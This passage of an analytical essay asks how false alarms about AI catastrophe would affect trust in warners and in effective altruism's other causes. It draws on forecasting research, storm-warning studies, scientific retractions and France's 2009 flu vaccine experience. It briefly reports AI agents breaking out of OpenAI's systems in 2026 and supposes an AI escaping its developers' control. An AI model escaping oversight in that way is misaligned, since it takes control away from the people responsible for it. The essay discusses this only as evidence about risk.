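Roulston and Smith chose the compliance curve for illustration, so the 30% figure is not advice for people warning about AI. They also point out that forecasters can report honest probabilities and let listeners decide when to act, which avoids having to guess what listeners stand to lose and how many false alarms they will put up with before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

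The argument that false alarms are worth tolerating when the possible loss is large enough can excuse almost any warning about extinction. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, the argument permits 999,999 false alarms for each real one, and most people would put the ratio for human extinction higher than that. The argument can show that a given probability is high enough to mention, but not that the probability is right. A run of false alarms can still be evidence that it was too high. If someone gave a 1% chance of disaster on 99 separate occasions, and that estimate was right each time, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disaster at all. If the estimate was 10% each time, the chance would be about one in 34,000, so 99 false alarms should lower trust in the person who said 10% far more than in the person who said 1%.

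### Nobody left to give credit

A person who warns of human extinction has almost no track record, unlike a weather forecaster, who builds one up within months. Extinction has never happened, and it may take decades to find out whether each warning was right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a good record on other subjects doesn't make up for this. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

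They add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it exactly, and the other does too, except for saying 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent record.

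This is a strong objection to taking a 1% estimate of extinction on trust, but it is weaker against the warnings of autumn 2026. Someone who warns of a 20% chance each year would lose half of a listener's trust after five years without a catastrophe. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and asks what outcome could show that a 30% chance of doom was wrong, since the forecaster can say the estimate allowed for either result. No single outcome could prove it wrong, but a decade without catastrophe would be evidence against it and would lower a listener's trust from 50% to 41%.

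A catastrophe would count in the warner's favour. In the example of the 10% warning, it would raise the listener's trust to 91%, because it was ten times as likely if the warner was calibrated. Before the decade begins, the listener gives that outcome a 5.5% chance, and the possible rise to 91% exactly balances the much likelier fall to 48%. If the catastrophe is extinction, no listener is left to make the upward revision. Everyone who ever judges the warner will have seen only the quiet outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated warner should expect to lose trust among the living. (A takeover that left people alive would be different, though hardly a consolation.)

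People who give warnings can regain lost trust only by making predictions that others will live to check. The best test of how informative such predictions are comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to be settled. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and subject experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, in July 2025. On that result alone, a listener should multiply the odds favouring the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by 8.6/2.3, or nearly four.

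The AI experts in the tournament were also more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38%. But among individual participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction. This is a weak test of judgement about AI, because many of the 38 questions concerned other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. The next batch of questions will be settled in 2030. For now, forecasting benchmarks well is a good reason to trust someone's other benchmark forecasts, but only a weak reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

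The tournament also asked people to predict one another's answers, as a proxy for accuracy on distant outcomes that nobody could check. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who best predicted others' answers put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst predictors put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand their opponents may worry less, but the gap could also have another cause. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical opinion will predict others' answers fairly well without understanding their arguments.

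Near misses are more direct evidence about the danger. Suppose the warner's view implied a 50% chance that an AI would escape its developers' control and do limited damage within a few years, and the sceptic's view implied 10%. Such an escape would multiply the odds that the warner is right by five and raise trust from 48% to 82%, a much larger change than the fall over the quiet decade. These figures are only illustrative. The escape would not count against a sceptic who had expected plenty of accidents, none of them fatal to humanity. Both therefore need to state their expectations beforehand, or each will say afterwards that the incident supports their view.

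### When the date moves

A forecaster can have honest reasons for repeatedly moving a date back, even though it looks like an attempt to avoid being proved wrong. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The median wait is then between six and seven years, and it is the same after a year without AGI, so an honest forecaster's median date moves back a year every year. Hinton's "5 to 20 years", repeated for three years, could be this kind of forecast. Years without AGI are still evidence against the 10% estimate, since under it twenty in a row would have only a 12% chance. The forecast becomes untestable if the forecaster ignores the years already passed each time they repeat it.

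In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, notes that people were growing more worried about AI with each new model. He argues that a good reasoner probably shouldn't be able to predict such a change in their own beliefs, and that anyone who can should make it now. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to add two years to a timeline next January should add them today.

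One reader objected that some changes in belief are predictable. If the risk of doom is 1% a year until 2050 and zero afterwards, belief in doom should fall with every safe year, from about 21% with 24 years to go to under 10% with ten to go. Carlsmith's principle still holds, because the small chance of a catastrophe balances the steady decline. A slow decline over safe years is not a sign of bad faith. A series of large revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, because it suggests that the forecaster keeps failing to learn from the last one.

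*AI 2027* does reasonably well by this standard. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. In April it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. It has also left the original scenario in place and continues to check it against events. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed their misses, including a predicted consolidation of China's AI projects that had apparently not happened. Assessment by outsiders would be better, but people who wanted to escape judgement would not have published the list.

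Honest revisions can still look like retreats. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its date for the possible destruction of humanity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with figures based on new medians. They admitted that they had not prominently published the old medians or the new most likely year, so they were partly responsible for the confusion.

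The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which makes their forecasts harder to test. They consider this more informative than guessing how much governments will intervene, and it may well be. But unless they state now how much of a slowdown would void the forecasts, they could use the assumption to excuse any miss. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) takes a similar precaution when it grades another forecast of AGI by 2027, listing in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

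## How do people in fact react to false alarms?

Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied false alarms for more than forty years, mostly false warnings of electric shocks, hurricanes, tornadoes and icy roads. They have found that false alarms can reduce trust in whoever issued the warning, though often by less than officials fear, and that people are poor at estimating how many false alarms they have experienced.

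Laboratory work on false alarms goes back to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* came out in 1984. Breznitz told volunteers that a painful electric shock was coming, called it off, and then announced another. The second announcement frightened them less. Disaster planners still use the idea. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites Breznitz and reports that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act early. But Breznitz measured fear, and people who are less afraid may still take shelter.

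### Storms that missed

In the summer of 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, about eight weeks later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded and found that the false alarm had no significant effect on whether people left the next time (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). One possible reason is that people can follow a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger for themselves.

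People have only minutes to respond to a tornado. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so the cry-wolf effect should be strong here if it is strong anywhere. Researchers usually measure the problem by the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different ratios. They estimated that a comparable tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

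This is some of the most worrying evidence in the field because deaths are hard to misreport. Simmons and Sutter also controlled for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and for how far ahead the warning came. But casualty figures don't show how people responded to the warnings, and regions with many false alarms could be more dangerous for some reason not included in the model.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to a future tornado. Tornadoes that struck without a warning also reduced trust, so a forecaster can't protect it simply by warning less often.

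*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) studied people's actions rather than their intentions. It surveyed 804 people by telephone soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios had done less to protect themselves. For a county whose ratio was ten percentage points higher, the results imply about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. If 60% of people would have acted in the county with the lower ratio, about 55% would have acted in the other. The same ten-point difference implies about 39% lower odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing.

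Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct numerical evidence that false alarms reduce protective action, and they urged caution about it. Only 11% of the households in their sample responded, and 31% of respondents were over 65. Almost 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false. These ratings did not predict whether people took protective action. People in counties with many false alarms sheltered less, apparently without noticing that there had been many.

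Four years later, a much larger study nearly reversed both findings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people online in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken action after a warning. Unexpectedly, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

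This need not mean that false alarms make people more careful. People who took shelter for nothing will remember the false alarm better than neighbours who ignored the siren, so taking shelter may be what makes false alarms seem common. The finding that actual false-alarm ratios made no difference is also weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The average county had only about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in the five years that Lim and colleagues counted, so one or two tornadoes could change its ratio a great deal. Nearly all the ratios were also high, averaging about 87%, so the survey can't show much about how people who have had few false alarms would behave.

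The surveys agree that people's perceptions of how often false alarms occur have little or no relation to the actual rate. The respondents in the southeast put their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and the correlation between individuals' beliefs and the actual ratio was practically zero. The Japanese study *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* also found no relation among 997 residents of Kyushu, a region with very heavy rain and frequent flood warnings. Kyushu residents who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt positively about false alarms.

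If people don't count false alarms, their impression of a forecaster's record may depend partly on how much they trust the forecaster. In the telephone survey, people who trusted their local weather forecasters more reported fewer false alarms, regardless of their county's actual false alarm ratio. People who already distrust a forecaster could therefore notice more errors and then trust the forecaster even less.

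People also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that should not have been issued, and one respondent said the forecasters "lied to us". A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

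The most recent overview, Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), concludes that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning. It gives the example of a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave about 10 metres high. The storm was extreme, but the damage in any one place depended on the tide and the shape of the coast. A resident whose street stayed dry could easily have thought the warning was wrong unless they understood how coastal flooding works.

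### Icy roads and a stated probability

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties, but researchers in a laboratory can change the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 participants to decide, over many imaginary nights, whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid. Poor decisions reduced their virtual earnings.

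One version of the aid recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Participants who got the nine extra false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made decisions that cost them money. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. According to the press release in InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

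The effects were subtle, which is about what one would expect from a difference of four percentage points. Most of the recommendations were false alarms in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how the first few false alarms affect someone who began with complete trust. It does show how an adviser can lose influence by being cautious. The aid with more false alarms also gave more correct warnings, 18 against 16, but participants listened to it less. However, Lim and colleagues note that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly increase compliance.

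Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and the quality of decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people are also more likely to trust warnings that include a probability. In two experiments described in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, participants put more trust in tornado warnings that gave a probability than in the plain map outline that the National Weather Service uses. They also understood the likelihood better, although colour-coding confused some of them.

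In another laboratory game, flat recommendations to take precautions lost influence more easily than forecasts with probabilities, because they sounded more certain than they were. Combining the two kept most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the size of the risk had led to the recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

These experiments are good evidence that giving a probability makes people trust a warning more. Research on people who have to decide whether to speak up provides the best evidence on whether it also limits the damage when the event doesn't happen.

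### The fear of looking foolish

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Without it, the virus would kill millions if it emerged, but if it didn't, the money would have been wasted. Half would have to warn under their own names, and half could do so anonymously. The researchers assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

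On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 among people whose names would be public and 5.25 among those who would be anonymous. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but the named group still leaned towards warning, with an average above the middle of the scale.

Other studies compared unlikely disasters with likely ones that would do about the same harm on average. A 1% chance of killing 100 million people and a 99% chance of killing one million both come to roughly a million expected deaths.

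| Participants | What they imagined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | An unlikely storm (1%) that would kill 100 million people, or a near-certain one (99%) that would kill one million | More willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24) |
| 381 Chinese participants | The same storms | More willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, for both storms |
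| 498 elected local officials in the US | A 1% chance that their municipality loses $100 million, or a 99% chance that it loses $1 million | Leaned more towards an unsigned newspaper article when the loss was unlikely, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale |
| 500 AI researchers | Severe but unlikely harm from AI, or moderate but likely harm | More worried about criticism for warning of the unlikely harm (3.56 against 2.96) |

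People were also more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so or when the risk was speculative. An astronomer who warns of an asteroid that anyone can see has little to fear if it misses, because the danger was obvious, but someone who warns of a new kind of AI behaviour is asking people to trust their judgement.

By late 2026, many people are warning of AI catastrophe, including senior researchers who have publicly given high odds of disaster, so fear of blame doesn't stop everyone. But it may affect which warnings the public hears. In a simulation by Caviola and colleagues, people who thought a risk very likely, or who cared less about their reputations, spoke first and made it easier for others to follow. If AI researchers behave like this, the earliest and best-known warnings will tend to come from the people with the highest estimates. The public will then hear more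 false alarms than it would if every expert spoke, and may judge the quieter experts by those false alarms.

Even defending the warners can add to this fear. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* points out that when defenders answer at once that no AI safety researcher cried wolf over an earlier GPT model, they accept that a single mistaken warning would have been shameful.

Most of these studies measured how much blame people expected. Two came closer to measuring blame itself. In one, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justified if the disaster didn't happen than if it did, even though the warner could not have known the outcome. This outcome bias suggests that people who fear blame are partly right. In the other, participants judged someone whose warning had not come true. They found that person more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had stated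 how likely the disaster was.

That is the most useful result for people who warn about AI, and it agrees with the experiments on ice and tornadoes. But the participants judged imaginary warners, and the researchers had just shown them exactly what the warner said. Nobody in these studies had to recall a probability from a three-year-old headline. The researchers also didn't follow real experts after a failed warning to see whether they lost invitations, grants or readers.

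As a remedy, they propose a system that lets experts warn anonymously. It would publish the experts' estimates, arguments and evidence, along with their expertise and perhaps the kind of organisation they work for. They also suggest that institutions routinely ask experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones, so that a person who names an unlikely danger is only answering a question.

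For AI, anonymity would help employees who fear for their jobs more than it would help famous scientists, whose names make people listen. But an anonymous expert can't build a public record, so listeners would find it harder to tell a careful forecaster from an alarmist. Publishing the estimates of a fixed panel and scoring the panel as a whole would solve part of this problem. Routine questions seem easier to adopt, and they would bring in the moderate estimates that now go unheard.

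### From sirens to AI

People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, and they may get another one next month. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants had dozens of chances to see the aid fail. Warnings of AI catastrophe cover years, and the earliest date given in a prominent one is late 2027. Repeated failures can't reduce trust if people have seen hardly any. But one conspicuous failure might reduce trust more when there are no successes to weigh against it.

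Volcanoes are a closer comparison, because eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière. The feared eruption never came, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. This suggests that people can forgive an expensive false alarm about a rare disaster more easily than a failure to warn of a real one. These are only a handful of cases, though, and a favourable judgement in hindsight doesn't show that the evacuees would have left as readily a second time.

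A less comforting example is Carnation, Washington, where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would probably panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. In the southeastern survey, 55% likewise said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it and follow directions. Waiting can be fatal below a broken dam, but looking for more information is reasonable with AI, where there may be months or years to decide.

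A simple mathematical model of flood warnings also suggests that false alarms do more harm when disasters are rare. In the model, the cry-wolf effect matters most in communities with strong flood defences, where there are few floods to restore people's trust in the warnings. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, a systematic review of disease warnings, also reports a prevention paradox, in which people may be less willing to comply with the next warning after precautions avert an outbreak. Three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, but roughly 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, and the visible damage reminds people that the warnings are sometimes right.

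The Wellington overview's reassuring conclusion depends on people understanding why the warning was given. Few people could explain how an AI might take over, and experts dispute whether it could. Near misses may partly make up for this. Respondents who thought a false alarm could be reasonable considered a funnel cloud enough to justify the warning. The AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's systems in 2026 could similarly justify AI warnings to the public, as long as people see the breakout as the kind of danger the warnings described.

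False alarms also do more harm when people gave up more for the precaution. After a false tornado warning, people in the southeast felt much more relief and gratitude and no more anger, but most had lost an hour or less. If a government had held up useful AI products for years because of a false warning, voters might feel less grateful, and the companies that lost money would keep reminding them of the delay.

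The biggest difference between weather warnings and AI warnings may be who gives them. The National Weather Service has no cause to promote, and a person who has stopped believing its tornado warnings will probably still check its rain forecast, though none of these studies measured trust in a warner's other advice. Advocates for AI safety have a cause and opponents, and their listeners can ignore them without any immediate inconvenience. Since people who distrust a forecaster perceive more false alarms, hostile audiences will probably see failures in warnings that sympathetic audiences consider reasonable. A carefully scored record of predictions will help mainly with the few people who read it.

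If 2027 passes without an AI catastrophe, people who trusted the warners will most likely lose a modest amount of trust in them, and less if they remember a stated probability. People who already suspected exaggeration will probably lose more. This forecast extrapolates from evidence about storms and imaginary viruses, and it could be far off in either direction. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have warned of nuclear war since at least the 1960s, and many people still take them seriously although no such war has come. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the campaigners could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and everyone agreed that the bombs worked.

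## Does lost credibility spread from one cause to others under the same name?

A failed AI warning would harm a malaria charity only if distrust of AI forecasts spread to other people giving advice on other subjects. Research on companies, scientists, vaccines and charities suggests that distrust does spread this way, usually in a weaker form and mostly to whatever resembles the thing that failed.

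### Why people blame the neighbours

An umbrella brand is one name shared by several products or causes, so that experience of one informs judgement of the others. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) models a company that puts an established product's name on a new one, whose quality buyers can learn only by trying it. If the new product is bad, buyers may conclude that both are. A company that knows its new product is poor therefore has a reason to sell it under another name, so buyers can treat the shared name as a sign of quality. The old product's reputation serves as a bond that the company forfeits if the new product disappoints.

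Effective altruists likewise put their reputation at risk when they turned from malaria to AI. People who had seen them choose charities carefully had a reason to listen to an odd claim about computers, and the claim was more credible because the movement had a good reputation to lose. A company that sells two products under one name owns both and can decide whether to take this risk, but the charities that distribute bed nets never agreed to stake their reputations on anyone's views about AI.

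Existing supporters, such as regular donors through GiveWell, may react most because they have donations to cancel. Rasmusen (2016) cites a study of brands with a sizeable share of one market that lent their name to a new product that failed. Afterwards, existing buyers of the original product bought less of it.

Reputations can also spread among people who have no common owner. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) treats a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge members by the group's past behaviour. People who know an organisation's own record well should therefore care less about the group's. For example, a donor who has read GiveWell's research for ten years has less need of a general opinion about effective altruists than a journalist who first heard the term last month.

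How far blame spreads also depends on what people think went wrong. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments to test when one brand's scandal damages beliefs about its competitors and the whole product category. Similarity seems to matter a great deal. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* gives the example of a soft drink criticized for its sugar, where people will blame other brands too if they see sugar as a problem with soft drinks in general. Car recalls follow a similar pattern. According to the American Marketing Association's *brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017), a 1% rise in concerns about one model costs a rival about $3.8 million a month in sales. The damage is most likely when the cars share a nameplate or a country of origin,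 or when the troubled brand dominates the market.

The public could explain a failed AI warning in several ways. If people decide that AI is hard to predict, malaria charities face little risk. If they blame the movement's way of reasoning, its work on engineered pandemics will lose credibility too. And if they decide that effective altruists are arrogant, they may distrust everything the movement recommends.

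### From a failed warning to a charity recommendation

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the movement's method is sound, and a failed warning lowers this to 40%. They also think the movement's recommendation of a particular charity has a 90% chance of being right if the method is sound and a 50% chance if it is not. The failed warning then lowers their confidence in the recommendation from 78% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) to 66% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5).

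If independent trials also support the charity, the observer might give the recommendation an 85% chance of being right even if the method were unsound. Their belief would then fall only from 88.5% to 87%. In general, the loss equals the fall in trust in the method multiplied by how much belief in the recommendation depends on whether the method is sound. Without the trials, the loss is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points. With them, it is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. Causes with evidence from outside the movement are therefore much better protected.

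Animal welfare falls in between, and some parts of it are safer than others. Anyone can check whether a supermarket has stopped selling eggs from caged hens, and people who already think cages are cruel don't rely on effective altruists for that view. But the case for helping insects relies on multiplying an uncertain estimate of the chance that they can suffer by their enormous numbers. Someone who has lost faith in that kind of reasoning over AI will probably not accept it for insects.

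The figures in this table are only illustrative:

| Recommendation | Chance it is right if the method is unsound | Belief before the failure | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 85% | 88.5% | 87% |
| Cage-free campaigns | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Insect welfare | 50% | 78% | 66% |

A 30-point fall in trust in the method is also more than most current warnings would justify if they failed. To fall from 70% to 40%, the observer must think the failure was 3.5 times as likely if the method is unsound as if it is sound. Assuming, as before, that an alarmist gives the same warning when the true risk is 1%, that fall would be justified if the warner had put the chance of catastrophe at about 72%. After a failed 10% warning, trust in the method should fall only to 68%, and belief in the untested charity should drop by less than one point.

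Even a 12-point fall need not change what a donor does. If a gift does no good when the recommendation is wrong, a fall from 78% to 66% in the chance that the recommendation is right lowers the gift's expected value by about 15%. A donor who cares only about results should keep giving unless another charity is almost as good. Donors who give partly because they admire the people involved may leave sooner.

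Trials also protect a charity's reputation only among people who know about and believe them. If the donor in the earlier example learned about the trials only from effective altruists, distrust of the movement could extend to its account of the evidence, and the reputation of the nets would be little safer than that of the insect work. It would be safer among donors who could also hear about the trials from a doctor or the World Health Organization.

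### What scientists do when a colleague is wrong

Some of the best measurements of spillover come from scientific retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. Because a retraction has a date, researchers can compare how often other scientists cite related work before and after it. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined over 1,100 biomedical retractions and compared about 60,000 papers on closely related topics with other papers from the same journals. The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations, while the related papers lost 5.7%, a loss that grew over time.

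*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) examined how a retraction affects citations to a researcher's other work. It compared 376 American medical researchers who had a paper retracted with 759 similar researchers who did not, counting only citations to earlier papers outside the retracted paper's narrow subfield. This resembles the case of someone who is wrong about AI and also gives advice about malaria. After a retraction, citations to these earlier papers fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group and showed no sign of recovering.

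The reason for the retraction made a large difference in both studies:

| Reason for the retraction | Related papers by other people | The same author's papers in other subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No loss on average | 8.2% fewer citations |
| Deception or other misconduct | 7.8% fewer citations | 17.6% fewer citations |

Authors who made an honest mistake lost some credibility on other subjects, but neighbouring authors were not, on average, hurt. The damage a failed AI warning would do to the reputation of global health work may therefore depend on whether people see effective altruism as one author or many. 80,000 Hours lists AI and global health on the same website, so it looks like one author with several subjects. GiveWell looks more like a neighbour of the AI forecasters. But people who talk about "the effective altruists" as a single group will probably not make that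 distinction.

The damage was also uneven within a field, falling mostly on the papers closest to the retracted one. Papers that had built directly on it lost 14.8% of their citations, while earlier papers that it had cited gained 6.1%. Azoulay and colleagues take this gain as a sign that researchers who stayed in the field were building on older, sounder work. The worry about other causes overlooks the possibility that some donors who become disillusioned with AI might return to global health, which is an older part of effective altruism and doesn't depend on AI forecasts.

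Scientists avoided the related papers for other reasons besides distrust. After a retraction, academics cited them less, but scientists at companies cited them almost as much as before. One explanation is that academics feared association with a tainted field would hurt their own reputations, while companies cared more about whether a result could lead to a product. American government funding for the affected fields also fell, by more than the number of new papers did. After the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang was found to have faked results on cloned embryos, South Korea cut back investment in stem cell research for five years, although some of his lesser claims later proved useful.

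This kind of avoidance could affect causes that the worked example treats as safe. Trial evidence that malaria nets work would not prevent it, because an official may believe the evidence and still not want to be seen with effective altruists.

People with middling opinions of the movement would change their minds most. *The Career Effects of Scandal* models observers as revising their opinions by Bayes' rule, so those who are already nearly certain change their opinions little. A failure that lowers one observer's trust from 70% to 40% would lower a committed supporter's from 95% to 84% and a sceptic's from 20% to 7%. The supporter mostly attributes the failure to bad luck, and the sceptic had little trust to lose.

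Little-known charities may also suffer more than famous ones. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* summarises a study of how scientists divide the blame when a paper with several authors is retracted. The most eminent tenth of authors lost almost no citations to their other work, but the rest lost a significant number. A small charity that people know only through effective altruism could be in a similar position to the less eminent authors.

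Scientists may be better than the public at judging each subject separately, since they can read a paper and evaluate it themselves. They also get a formal notice that something was wrong. Nobody will issue such a notice for an AI warning, so people will disagree about whether it failed, and much of the audience may never react.

### The pandemic that disappointed France

France's experience with swine flu in 2009 is closer to a failed warning of catastrophe. Health authorities prepared for a dangerous pandemic and the government bought massive amounts of vaccine, but the illness was fairly mild for most people. *Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability of A/H1N1 Swine-Origin Influenza* suggests that the gap between the predicted disaster and the actual disease, together with arguments about safety, could explain why so many people refused the vaccine.

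Distrust soon spread to other vaccines. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination during the 2009 influenza A(H1N1)* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) compared large national telephone surveys. The share of French adults unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from 9.6% in 2005 to 38.2% in the next survey, which ran from October 2009 to June 2010. Opposition peaked at about 40% in December and January, when the French media began to attack the authorities for exaggerating the threat, and fell to 31% by June.

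Part of this rise reflected opposition to one vaccine. Half of the people unfavourable to vaccination in general named the swine flu vaccine when asked which ones they opposed, and only 5% opposed all vaccines. Without everyone who named that vaccine, about 19% of adults were still unfavourable, twice the share in 2005. But opposition was already above 30% in October, and there is no survey data for the four years before that, so the pandemic may not be the only cause.

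People's behaviour changed too. Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, used insurance records of the vaccines that pharmacies supplied, which are more reliable than people's own reports. Seasonal flu vaccination had been rising among people at high risk. In the season after the pandemic, it fell by 12% among those aged 65 or over and by 13–25% in most groups of younger people with chronic illnesses. Five years later it had hardly recovered, except where the authorities recommended the vaccine to a new group and started sending them vouchers for free doses. A recommendation without a new voucher made no difference.

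*Promoting HPV vaccination at school* reports that French school staff discussing the HPV vaccine still brought up the handling of the 2009 pandemic years later and wondered about the authorities' competence. Staff who filled in the study's questionnaire nevertheless had high confidence in vaccination itself.

A flu warning that the public considered exaggerated seems to have harmed ordinary flu vaccination for years. This is the strongest evidence that effective altruism's other causes could suffer if warnings about AI appear to fail. But the ordinary vaccine was nearly the same product as the new one and came from the same authorities, and fears that the new vaccine was unsafe may also have contributed. Within effective altruism, the closest equivalent to the ordinary vaccine is work on engineered pandemics. Providing bed nets has much less in common with work on AI than the two vaccines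 had with each other.

### Trust spread as well as distrust

In the United States, the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines seems to have lowered flu vaccination in some states and raised it in others. UCLA Health's *Factors causing low COVID-19 vaccination have spilled over to lower flu vaccination* describes a comparison of states that Richard Leuchter and colleagues published in 2022. The share of adults who got a flu vaccine fell from 43.7% to 39.2% in states with below-average COVID-19 vaccination, and rose from 49.0% to 52.8% in states where COVID-19 vaccination was highest. Leuchter proposed that people were applying their opinion of COVID-19 vaccines, good or bad, to flu vaccines.

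The researchers did not ask people why they had skipped the flu vaccine, and other differences between the states could explain some of the gap. Flu vaccination among children fell everywhere, even where COVID-19 vaccination was high, so opinions carrying over from one vaccine to the other can't explain the whole pattern. Among people over 65, flu vaccination stayed fairly stable.

A more recent experiment found no spillover. Viskupič and Wiltse (2025), in *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements*, randomly divided South Dakota voters into three groups. One read a message encouraging flu vaccination, another read the same message with a note that people could get a COVID-19 vaccine at the same time, and the control group read neither. Among the 591 people analyzed, the average stated likelihood of getting a flu vaccine, on a scale from 1 to 5,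 was 3.6 both in the control group and among those who read about COVID-19. Republicans, whom the researchers expected to react most, averaged 3.1 in the control group and 3.3 after the COVID-19 message, not a significant difference.

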